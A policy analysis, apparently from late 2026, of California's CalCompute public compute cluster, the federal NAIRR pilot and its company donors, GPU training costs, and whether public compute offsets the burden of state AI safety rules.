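The surcharge is only a recommendation. No bill in the new session contains it yet, because the newly elected Legislature first meets on 7 December 2026. AVERI urged Newsom, who leaves office in January 2027, to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report in a statement published by the California Governor's Office. He called it "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work with the Legislature on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. He did not mention CalCompute or the surcharge in the statement, but on his campaign page *Artificial Intelligence*, he promised to "fund CalCompute fully and make it operational" for startups, researchers and public institutions. The page includes no cost estimate or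 funding source.

The Legislature would also have to decide who selects and pays the verification organizations before it could set a surcharge. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, praised the report but noted that it leaves this decision to lawmakers. A good argument for having the state pay is that a tester that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. But if the state paid the testers directly, there would be no developer fees to add a surcharge to. Lawmakers could solve this by having developers pay into a fund that the state uses to hire the testers and support CalCompute.

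The timing makes the levy a poor way to get CalCompute started. GovOps does not have to certify verification organizations until January 2028, so a surcharge might raise little or nothing before then. The official consortium needs an estimated $2.5 million for its plan, and Becerra could ask for that in his first budget.

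## How the National AI Research Resource works and who uses it

The National AI Research Resource gives researchers and teachers time on machines that federal agencies, universities and technology companies already run, rather than on a supercomputer of its own. This allowed the federal government to open a pilot in January 2024 without first buying a cluster, and about 900 research teams and educators got access over the next two and a half years. But much of the computing comes from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, and Congress has not yet passed a law making the programme permanent.

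### A $2.6 billion plan and a much smaller pilot

Congress started by asking for a plan, as California did later. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, to set up a task force with the White House's science office. The U.S. Code's *National AI Research Resource Task Force* required the members to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of a national resource. Its definition of the resource, which does not mention companies, describes a system that gives "researchers and students" access to computing and to data sets ready for use in AI.

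The task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organisations, according to NSF. They included Fei-Fei Li, who later opposed SB 1047, and Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud. Like CalCompute's statutory consortium, the task force had to dissolve after submitting its report.

The NAIRR Task Force finished its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), in January 2023. It asked for $2.6 billion over six years and expected outside providers to own most of the resources, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023). FedScoop breaks the budget down into $750 million every two years to keep the resources up to date and $55 million to $65 million a year for operations. It describes the $750 million as an extra request, but that is probably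 a mistake, because three payments of $750 million ($2.25 billion) plus six years of operations come to about $2.6 billion.

The repeated payments were meant to keep pace with new chips. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) warn that a single purchase could leave researchers with a "plentiful but obsolete" resource.

Congress did not fund the task force's plan, which would have cost more than $430 million a year on average. President Biden went ahead on a smaller scale. His Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot. NSF met the deadline with 10 other agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reports that organisers expected tens of millions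 of dollars in support from federal agencies over two years, and a similar amount from the private sector.

### The two halves of Biden's order

Executive Order 14110 also required companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. California's bills later used the same threshold.

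President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to require the reports on a regular schedule but had not finished it when Biden left office.

The pilot continued. In its 2026 budget request, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, NSF said it would "continue to support" NAIRR and justified its AI spending with an order Trump had signed. NSF now presents the programme as part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

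Officials did change how they described the programme. In 2024, NSF said the pilot would at first support research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The call for proposals that opened that May, reproduced in the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024), listed AI safety among its subject areas. NSF's current goals refer instead to "interpretability, security and trust". The work still includes safety research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used the pilot to show that attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Another project, at Northeastern University, will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

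The order's reporting duty had no basis apart from the order itself and the emergency powers Biden invoked in it. The pilot, which imposed no obligations, relied on NSF's existing authority to pay for research computing, machines that federal agencies already had, and companies that had volunteered. A president who ended it would have upset universities across the country and gained little.

California has so far had the opposite result. SB 53's safety duties are in force, but its public compute cluster has no money. In both cases, putting safety duties and public compute in one document did little to link their outcomes, because each depended on its own legal basis, funding and supporters. The federal case is weaker evidence on whether pairing them helps to pass a bill, because Biden did not need legislators' votes for an executive order. It does show one risk of relying on an executive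 order, since Trump could revoke it by himself, whereas repealing a statute would have required Congress.

### An operations centre without a law behind it

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). In September 2025, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run a longer-lasting version. Congress had still not authorised a full-scale programme, despite support from both parties, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

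A year later, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center at the University of California, San Diego. The centre will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. Their tasks include coordinating the organisations that supply computing, building a single national website for users, and providing training and support (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

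The award is worth $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for operations alone. It does not pay for research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, but the operations centre can use it to make existing machines easier to find and use.

A $100 million federal programme for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which NSF announced in August 2026, may also help. The operations centre will coordinate with the hubs. But NSF's own future is uncertain. Its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), which Congress can accept or reject, includes $655 million for AI, though AAU, an association of research universities, calculates that the request would cut NSF's total budget by 54 percent.

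The award also matters for California because the University of California is the preferred home for CalCompute. One of its campuses now has five years of funding to run a national programme that allocates computing time, so a state cluster could start with experienced staff.

The Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act, or CREATE AI Act, would put NAIRR into law. The House Science Committee approved one version in September 2024. Axios (2024) described NAIRR at the time as meant to increase competition and encourage responsible AI development. That Congress ended before the bill passed. Members introduced it again on 26 March 2025, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*, and the committee approved an amended version 29 to 0 in June 2026.

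The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would require NSF to establish NAIRR, but only if the agency's director decides that the pilot has been successful. It identifies the pilot by citing Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. NSF could choose a nongovernmental organisation to run the programme and could charge users fees, as long as it offered some free access. NSF would have to seek contributions from companies, universities and nonprofits.

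The bill does not authorise any specific sum. Like SB 53's CalCompute section, it would settle who runs the programme and leave funding for later. Unlike CalCompute, NAIRR already has computers to share and people using them.

### How a researcher gets computing time

Under the rules that the pilot published in 2024, researchers at academic institutions in the United States could apply for compute. A biologist at a small college without suitable GPUs, for example, could apply to train a model to recognise diseased cells. Researchers at nonprofits, federal agencies, federally funded research centres, and state, local and tribal agencies could also apply.

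Startups and small businesses qualified only if they had federal grants. The CREATE AI Act would set a similar rule, although NSF and the White House science office could jointly admit other kinds of organisation. A startup funded entirely by venture capital would therefore have no access unless officials made an exception.

The biologist would go through these steps, which come from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

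1. She looks through a catalogue of computers, cloud services and models, and chooses one that suits her project or asks the pilot to choose for her.
2. She writes a proposal of up to three pages, in which she explains the science and justifies the amount of computing she wants. There is no fixed upper limit.
3. She submits it by the 15th of the month. Reviewers assess its merit and decide by the end of that month or the next.
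4. If her first choice does not have enough capacity, the pilot moves her project to another resource, as far as availability allows.
5. She receives access for 12 months and works on the provider's system, under that provider's own privacy and security arrangements.

The task force had proposed a second route, in which federal agencies would receive a share of the computing and award it directly to researchers.

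Three pages is short for a research proposal, which helps applicants at colleges that have no grant-writing staff. But the pilot does not give the biologist any money. She needs other funding for salaries, laboratory work and data collection, and is expected to have it already. Such funding has become harder to find. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* that NSF funded 19 percent of the proposals it received in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26 percent a year earlier.

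### Federal machines and company contributions

The publicly funded part of the pilot consists mainly of supercomputers built for scientific research. The Department of Energy offered time on Summit, one of its largest machines, and on test systems for new AI chips. The San Diego centre contributed two NSF-supported computers, Expanse and Voyager, according to UC San Diego. Northeastern's project uses DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Other agencies contribute mostly data and expertise. For example, NASA provides data sets for developing models, and the National Institutes of Health provides medical data.

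Companies and nonprofits contribute computing time, credits, models and software. NSF lists their commitments during the pilot phase, which include:

| Contributor | Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Cloud computing, software licences and training | $30 million, including $24 million of computing |
| Microsoft | Credits for its Azure cloud, and access to models | $20 million |
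| Datavant | Tools for linking health records while protecting privacy, and staff time | $2.6 million |
| Vocareum | Online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students | $2.4 million |
| OpenAI | Credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects; access for colleges that serve minority students | Up to $1.25 million |
| Omidyar Network | Computing, staff time and expertise | $500,000 |
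| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours | Not stated |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 research projects | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change | Not stated |

The contributions with a stated value add up to about $57 million, and Nvidia and Microsoft account for $50 million of that. Almost none of it is cash. The companies set the values themselves, and list prices can be much higher than the cost of providing the service.

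Nvidia's $24 million gift consisted of 1,000 "node-months", according to FedTech (2024). A node-month is the use of one server for one month. If each server had eight GPUs, as Nvidia's usually do, the gift came to about 5.8 million GPU-hours, valued at roughly $4.10 each. At the $2.00 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the same amount of time would cost less than $12 million. Nvidia's price included software and support, and renting chips cost more in early 2024, so the company did not necessarily exaggerate the gift's value. But NSF might have gotten more computing from $24 million in cash, which it could have spent wherever it found the best price.

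Donated computing can also cost the public money. For example, the San Diego centre received an NSF grant to help researchers use Nvidia's cloud effectively.

### Who has used the pilot

The number of users has grown steadily, although officials count them in different ways. In March 2026, NSF reported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. When it announced the operations centre in September, it reported more than 800 research projects. Bruch counts approximately 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states over the first two and a half years. That figure includes teachers who used the pilot for their classes, so it is not a count of research projects.

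Requests to the NAIRR Pilot outnumbered approved projects. An earlier presentation from the pilot reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, though some requests may still have been under review. It also reported that researchers were using 80 percent of the resources partners had offered.

Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The pilot adds a modest amount of computing for each team. If the $57 million from companies and nonprofits consisted entirely of computing and 900 users shared it equally, each would get about $63,000 worth, enough to rent four GPUs for about 11 months at $2.00 per GPU-hour. The real amounts vary widely, and this estimate leaves out the federal supercomputers.

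Some kinds of colleges may benefit more than others even when a programme reaches all 50 states. The best evidence comes from older programmes. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the country, made up about 71 percent of users of national research computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. These figures end before the NAIRR pilot began and do not directly measure who used it.

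NAIRR could turn out similarly, because it does not pay for the research itself and the leading universities win more grants. But it could instead spread access more widely, because its short application and classroom programme make it easier for a teaching college to take part, and the new regional hubs may also help. NSF could settle the question by publishing how much computing time each type of institution receives. A count of users would not be enough, because a professor who runs a class exercise and a team that trains a large model would each count once.

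### The dispute over dependence on company clouds

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, criticised the idea of NAIRR in 2021, while the task force was still at work. It argued that if the government built a national resource on the largest companies' clouds, it would make researchers more dependent on those companies while claiming to make AI more democratic.

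The markets for AI chips and cloud computing are concentrated. Taufer and colleagues, who support NAIRR and want Congress to fund it fully, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 80 percent. They estimate that a few providers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, control more than two thirds of the cloud market. Students who train models on Azure through the pilot may keep using it later, as may those who learn on donated Nvidia chips. Some suppliers have also campaigned for the programme. In 2024, IBM said it had endorsed the CREATE AI Act and pushed for full funding.

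Donors can influence what researchers study, even without interfering in their projects. Anthropic offered its model for work on climate change. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in credits for scientific challenges such as drug discovery, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. These are worthwhile subjects, but a researcher who wants to study the market power of cloud companies is less likely to find a donor. Taufer and colleagues note that independent evaluation of companies' models requires access to advanced computing, and that large companies have little incentive to provide that access to potential competitors.

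OpenAI's contribution partly addresses this concern, because the company set aside up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. But OpenAI can decide whether to renew these credits, as it can with those it gave METR.

Supporters of the mixed approach can reply that without it the programme would probably have been much smaller, or would not have existed. Congress had not funded the $2.6 billion plan, and NSF could not have bought and installed a large cluster in 90 days. Researchers already rented computing from these companies or did without it. Taufer and colleagues argue that the government "cannot, and should not" try to compete with private industry, but should support the people and problems that large companies neglect.

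Researchers do not have to use the companies' machines, because the pilot's catalogue includes federal supercomputers and a project can move from one provider to another. This is an advantage over a programme that only hands out one company's credits, but it helps less when a researcher needs a particular company's model or many of the newest chips.

SB 53 requires CalCompute to be publicly owned. Public ownership would reduce the dependence but not end it, because the cluster would probably still run on Nvidia's chips, as Empire AI Beta does.

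Control over the rules matters as well as ownership. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) places NAIRR among shared resources that communities might govern together, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. One of Ostrom's principles is that people subject to the rules should be able to help change them. By that standard, NAIRR is only partly a commons. The operations centre will have a user forum and ways to give feedback, but NSF and the providers can make the important decisions without the users' agreement.

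The critics are most persuasive about the long term. Borrowing computing from companies was a sensible way to start a pilot quickly. But if NAIRR becomes permanent and Congress still provides no regular money for machines, the companies will decide each year how much computing researchers get from them. The $35 million award pays for coordination, so it does not solve this problem. The $750 million every two years that the task force proposed would have let NSF replace a donor that left, or bargain with it.

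### Public compute in the federal AI bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have been working on a draft framework that would again combine public compute and safety rules, this time in a statute. According to Roll Call (2026), the framework would establish NAIRR in law, along with CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It would also include provisions on frontier model safety and AI's effects on workers, and would override many state AI laws.

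The House Science Committee kept public compute and new rules for AI developers in separate bills, so members could vote for public compute without accepting the rules. In June 2026, it approved the CREATE AI Act, the AI Security and Innovation Act and eight other AI bills, which it presented as a bipartisan package. The vote for the CREATE AI Act was unanimous, which suggests that public compute can win support without safety duties, at least in this committee and when the bill provides no funding.

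A popular programme like NAIRR could attract votes for the broader draft, whose plan to override state laws is more controversial. Wiener may have had the same hope for CalCompute. Some supporters of AI regulation also want NAIRR for its own sake. MacKenzie notes in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* that the campaign group ARI endorsed the CREATE AI Act.

If the draft became law and overrode SB 53's safety duties, it would probably leave the CalCompute section in force, because that section does not regulate companies. California would then have a federal guarantee of NAIRR and a state plan for a public cluster, but not the safety rules that Wiener passed alongside that plan.

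## How much computing a public cluster can supply

With tens of millions of dollars, California could probably buy a cluster of about 1,000 modern GPUs. That cluster would take years to train one model at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it could support hundreds of smaller research projects a year.

### Training a model at the 10^26 threshold

Suppose a GPU has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and reaches 40 percent of that peak in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each GPU performs

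10^15 × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations per day

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 2.9 million GPU-days. A cluster of 1,000 such GPUs would need almost eight years, and a cluster of 10,000 would need about 290 days. Either way, the run would take about 69 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2.00 per GPU-hour.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that no chips fail and nobody else uses the cluster. At 25 percent utilisation, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, the run would take 1.6 times as long and cost 1.6 times as much.

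Two dollars is also less than most renters paid in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 for completed deals with specialised GPU cloud companies in mid-October, and a median advertised price of $3.53. Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the same 16-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* listed it at $3.68 per hour in spring 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $5.45 in November 2026 for a group of the newest chips that includes the B200.

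| Chip and price per hour | Time on 1,000 GPUs | Time on 10,000 GPUs | Rental cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 (assumed) | 7.9 years | 289 days | $139 million |
| H100 at $2.74 (deals, October 2026) | 7.9 years | 289 days | $190 million |
| H100 at $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | 7.9 years | 289 days | $245 million |
| B200 at $3.68 (spring 2026) | 3.5 years | 129 days | $114 million |
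| B200 at $5.45 (advertised, November 2026) | 3.5 years | 129 days | $168 million |

The B200 cuts the time by more than half and, at advertised prices, does the same work for about 30 percent less than an H100. Renters may have trouble finding chips. SemiAnalysis marked H100s as sold out for on-demand rental from February to April 2026.

### Public machines and the largest private data centres

GPU counts can mislead because some GPUs are many times faster than others. Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, which *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines by the peak performance of one H100. By Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit arithmetic, the older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, the L40 as a little under a fifth, and the A10 as about an eighth.

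California's universities and colleges already share a cluster called CENIC AIR, named after the nonprofit that runs their computer network. Bruch (2026), in *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms*, reports that it had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses in March 2026. The cluster is part of the National Research Platform, a nationwide pool of university machines. CENIC gives the platform's total as 1,465 GPUs on an undated page.

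Many of these GPUs are much slower than an H100. San Diego State University hosts 68 L40s and four A100s for the pool, which together equal about 14 H100s. The platform's National Science Foundation-funded part has 64 A100s and 288 A10s, according to ACCESS, a federal programme that allocates research computing. Those 352 GPUs equal about 57 H100s. If CENIC AIR has a similar mix, its 1,044 GPUs equal roughly 200 H100s, or more if other campuses bought faster chips.

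The table compares that estimate with the four largest private sites by computing power in Epoch AI's data, which the group last updated on 23 November 2026. The last column shows how long each would take to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation if all its chips worked on one run.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| CENIC AIR, March 2026 | About 200 (estimate) | 40 years |
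| A cluster of 10,000 H100s (hypothetical) | 10,000 | 289 days |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | 3.8 days |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 3.5 days |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 2.8 days |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 2.0 days |

In practice, CENIC AIR could not train such a model, because its machines are on separate campuses and a large run needs chips that can exchange data constantly over very fast links. The private sites would take longer than the times in the table, since their owners use many of the chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments. But even if only a tenth of Colossus 2's chips were used, the run would finish in three weeks.

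The federal government has much larger machines than California's campuses do. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) describes Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, as the first exascale supercomputer in operation, meaning it can perform at least 10^18 operations per second. That is 1,000 times an H100's 10^15, but the exascale rating is for the very precise arithmetic that physics simulations need. Frontier does the less precise arithmetic of AI training several times faster, so for that purpose it equals more than 1,000 H100s. AI researchers get only some of its time because they share it with scientists in many other fields.

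A public cluster also falls behind the largest AI data centre while the state is building it. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a state fixes the size of its cluster and then takes two years to plan and build it, the largest data centre would grow about elevenfold in that time at this rate. Growth may slow, however. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which is less than the trend implies.

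A well-funded state could still cross the threshold. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Empire AI's planned 15-megawatt centre could hold about 18,000 H100-equivalents and perform 10^26 operations in just over five months. But all of Empire AI's other research projects would have to wait until that run finished.

### Why a one-time grant is not enough

Suppose California pays $40 million for a cluster equal to 1,000 H100s and expects it to last five years. The purchase price comes to $8 million a year. The state would also have to pay for:

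- **Electricity.** At Colossus 2, each H100-equivalent needs about 0.85 kilowatts. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent, and that data centres use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. The midpoints of those ranges give about 7 million kilowatt-hours a year for the cluster, or $1.4 million at an assumed 20 cents each.
- **Staff.** Ten people to run the machines, keep them secure and help users would cost $2 million a year, at an assumed $200,000 each including benefits.
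- **Repairs.** Another $600,000 a year, also an assumption, would pay for spare parts and service contracts.

The running costs total $4 million a year, so a $40 million grant covers only two thirds of the five-year cost of $60 million. After five years, the state needs another grant for new chips.

Owning could still be cheaper than renting. Under these assumptions the cluster costs $12 million a year, while renting 1,000 H100s around the clock at $2.74 per hour each would cost the state $24 million. If the state could rent only the hours it needed, owning would still save money as long as the cluster was in use more than half the time. The comparison depends heavily on the purchase price, which the consortium would have to get from suppliers.

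It is hard to say how quickly chips lose value. Sarı found that the median advertised price of the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 per hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The available models and sellers changed over that time, so the medians don't track the price of a single chip. But they suggest that a shortage of computing has recently kept chips valuable for longer.

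Universities keep chips even longer than one would expect from the market. In October 2026, Unity, a research cluster shared by universities in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, still offered 224 RTX 2080 Ti cards, gaming cards that Nvidia released in 2018. Students can learn on them, but each has only 11 gigabytes of memory, too little for many current models.

Small colleges have particular trouble staffing a cluster, because one with 50 GPUs needs much of the same expertise as one with 1,000. Frank Wuerthwein, who directs the San Diego Supercomputer Center, told Bruch that only 14 of California's more than 400 colleges and universities are research-intensive enough that they might afford their own team. CENIC AIR deals with this by letting colleges buy the machines while a central team operates them.

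In *AI Infrastructure for All*, a presentation from early 2026, Wuerthwein proposed expanding this model to 1,000 colleges, with 10,000 GPUs serving a million students a year. A fee of $10 per student would sustain the programme. That is $10 million a year, or $1,000 per GPU, whereas renting an H100 for a year costs $24,000. The fee is low partly because the colleges would buy the hardware themselves.

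CalCompute could use the same central team to save on staff, but it would still need its own money for chips.

### What researchers can do with a smaller cluster

Most AI research needs far less than 10^26 FLOP. For many projects the first limit is memory, because the GPUs have to hold all of a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Training all of its parameters takes about eight times as much memory, because the training software stores extra numbers for each one.

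For training, a common rule of thumb is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The following examples assume H100s at 40 percent utilisation:

| GPUs | Example of what they can do |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | Run an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, test it and study its internal computations |
| 16 | Fine-tune all of that model's parameters on 100 million tokens in about two hours |
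| 100 | Train a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens in 12 days |
| 1,000 | Do the same in 29 hours, or about 300 times a year |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Hospital researchers, for example, might do this to make a model better at reading medical notes. The two-hour run in the table would cost about $80 at October's prices. Researchers usually have to repeat runs many times with different settings, so a whole study might cost thousands of dollars.

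Evaluation can take just as little computing. Having the same model write 2,000-token answers to 100,000 questions takes roughly one GPU-day at 40 percent utilisation, and several at the lower utilisation common when models write text. Tests in which a model works as an agent for hours take much more.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. They record the numbers inside the model as it processes text, look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as deception, and change those numbers to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This requires direct access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can do it freely only on open-weight models.

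More GPUs would not give outside researchers access to closed models, because the developer would still have to allow it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats providing computing and giving outsiders access to models as separate problems. More computing would still help, because methods developed on open models may later work on closed ones. But some behaviours may appear only in the largest models, and researchers cannot use a small cluster to study how those behaviours develop during training.

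Teaching may be the easiest way for a public cluster to reach many people. In the 2025 academic year, 24 percent of UC San Diego's undergraduates used shared computing and data in their courses, according to Wuerthwein. In a class at Berkeley, 122 students used a language model to help draw the Manhattan skyline in 3D. California's community colleges and state universities together have about 2.7 million students. If a quarter of them used the cluster and one GPU served 100 students, as in Wuerthwein's proposal, they would need nearly 7,000 GPUs, more than six times as many as CENIC AIR had in March 2026. Many of the GPUs needed could be slower, cheaper chips.

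Colleges can also use public machines to run open-weight models as an alternative to ChatGPT. Echelman reports that the community colleges are asking the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month. At that price, accounts for all 2.2 million community college students would cost $264 million a year, although such a large customer could probably get a discount. An adviser to the community colleges told Echelman that university-designed models are cheaper and more private but less intuitive, so students have to write better prompts.

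### Is computing what holds researchers back?

The best-known evidence of a computing gap comes from *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It examined who gained after 2012, when researchers using GPUs won an image recognition contest and made deep learning suddenly popular. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, it compared AI conferences with conferences in other areas of computer science.

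Ahmed and Wahed found that large technology firms published 44 more papers per AI conference each year than the comparison predicted, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. Ahmed and Wahed also found from the text of the papers that the large firms did more deep learning work than universities did, which they took as evidence that access to computing explained part of the gap.

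The study is better evidence that AI research became concentrated than that computing was the cause, because it counted papers and did not measure computing. Large firms also had private data, paid higher salaries, and had hired many professors away from universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) later found that purely academic teams had become less common in the areas that need the most computing, and that academics were relying more on models from industry. These findings fit the computing explanation better, though those areas also attract the highest salaries.

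Researchers gave a different answer in 2022, when CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed them about what limited their work. Micah Musser and others published the first results in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same survey, so the two publications are not independent evidence. The survey drew on a list of about 31,000 researchers and received 410 complete responses, two thirds of them from academics.

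Ninety percent of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of computing. If their budget doubled, 52 percent said they would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy computing. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers, although the academics' GPUs may have been slower.

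Gelles and colleagues found that 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing, but 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason. Academics were more likely than people in industry to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Respondents who used the most computing worried most about getting enough in future.

The survey may understate the problem. Researchers tend to choose questions they can answer with the machines they have, so they may never think of a project that would need 1,000 GPUs, let alone reject it. People who left the field because they lacked computing were less likely to be surveyed. The survey also took place in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the largest models mattered less to the rest of the field, so its answers are a poor guide to what researchers need now.

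Newer figures show a wider gap. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Even if the four GPUs available to a typical academic were all H100s, training the 7-billion-parameter model in the table would take about ten months. These figures do not show whether academics would rather have more GPUs or another research assistant.

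Some of the shortage affects only the fastest chips. According to its *Reservations* page, the National Research Platform limits the use of A100s because many people were using them for jobs that did not need such powerful chips. Groups that contributed A100s have unlimited access, and others can ask for more. A public cluster could relieve some shortages by matching projects to suitable machines, without buying more hardware.

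The older and newer evidence is compatible if a minority of researchers need far more computing than they have, while most need people and data first. A large cluster would then help that minority most. CSET warned that providing large-scale computing could make existing inequalities worse, and recommended combining it with support for talent. SB 53 partly does this by requiring CalCompute to have staff who train and help users. Most of the survey's respondents said research grants would be useful, but SB 53 provides none, so a professor with free GPU time might still have no money to pay a student to use it.

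## Does public compute offset the effect of safety rules on competition?

Public compute does little to directly offset the cost of safety rules, because most of the people who would use a public cluster do not work for companies that the rules cover. SB 53 also creates little cost to offset. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and most published estimates of the cost of similar rules are less than one percent of the price of one frontier training run. A public cluster might help competition more slowly, for example by training people or running a public alternative to ChatGPT, but there is little evidence for this.

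### The test and three cases

Suppose that a safety rule costs a company an amount F each year for staff, lawyers and outside evaluators, and that a public cluster gives each eligible user computing worth S. Then

net burden on a company = F − S

Public compute directly offsets the rule only if the company that pays F also receives S, and the offset is complete if S is at least as large as F. If a different organisation receives S, the cluster may still be a good use of money, but the company that pays F is no better off.

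S is what the computing is worth to the user, which can be less than its market price. Free GPU time helps a company cover compliance costs such as legal fees only if the company would have bought the computing anyway and can spend the savings on those costs. A frontier developer always needs more computing, so free GPU time is almost as good as cash to it.

| | F under SB 1047 | F under SB 53 | S from a public cluster |
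|---|---|---|---|
| **University laboratory** | None in practice | None in practice | Likely |
| **Startup adapting an open model** | None, unless the extra training is enormous | Probably none | Only if the cluster admits startups |
| **Would-be frontier developer with $300 million in revenue** | All the bill's duties | Basic duties only | Unlikely, and small next to a training run |

A university laboratory would receive the compute subsidy without bearing the cost of complying with the safety rules. The duties in both bills begin at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), and the cluster that California's campuses share would need decades to perform that many.

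SB 1047 would not have applied to a startup that adapted an open model unless the startup reached the bill's threshold for adapted models, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/700,000 of that threshold. Renting enough H100s to reach the threshold would cost about $57 million at October 2026 prices.

SB 53 is less clear about adapted models. JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* notes that the count of operations includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. A startup that fine-tunes an open model already above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have a frontier model, but it probably would not be a frontier developer. In the summary given in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use"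 enough computing to pass the threshold, which most naturally means the startup's own computing.

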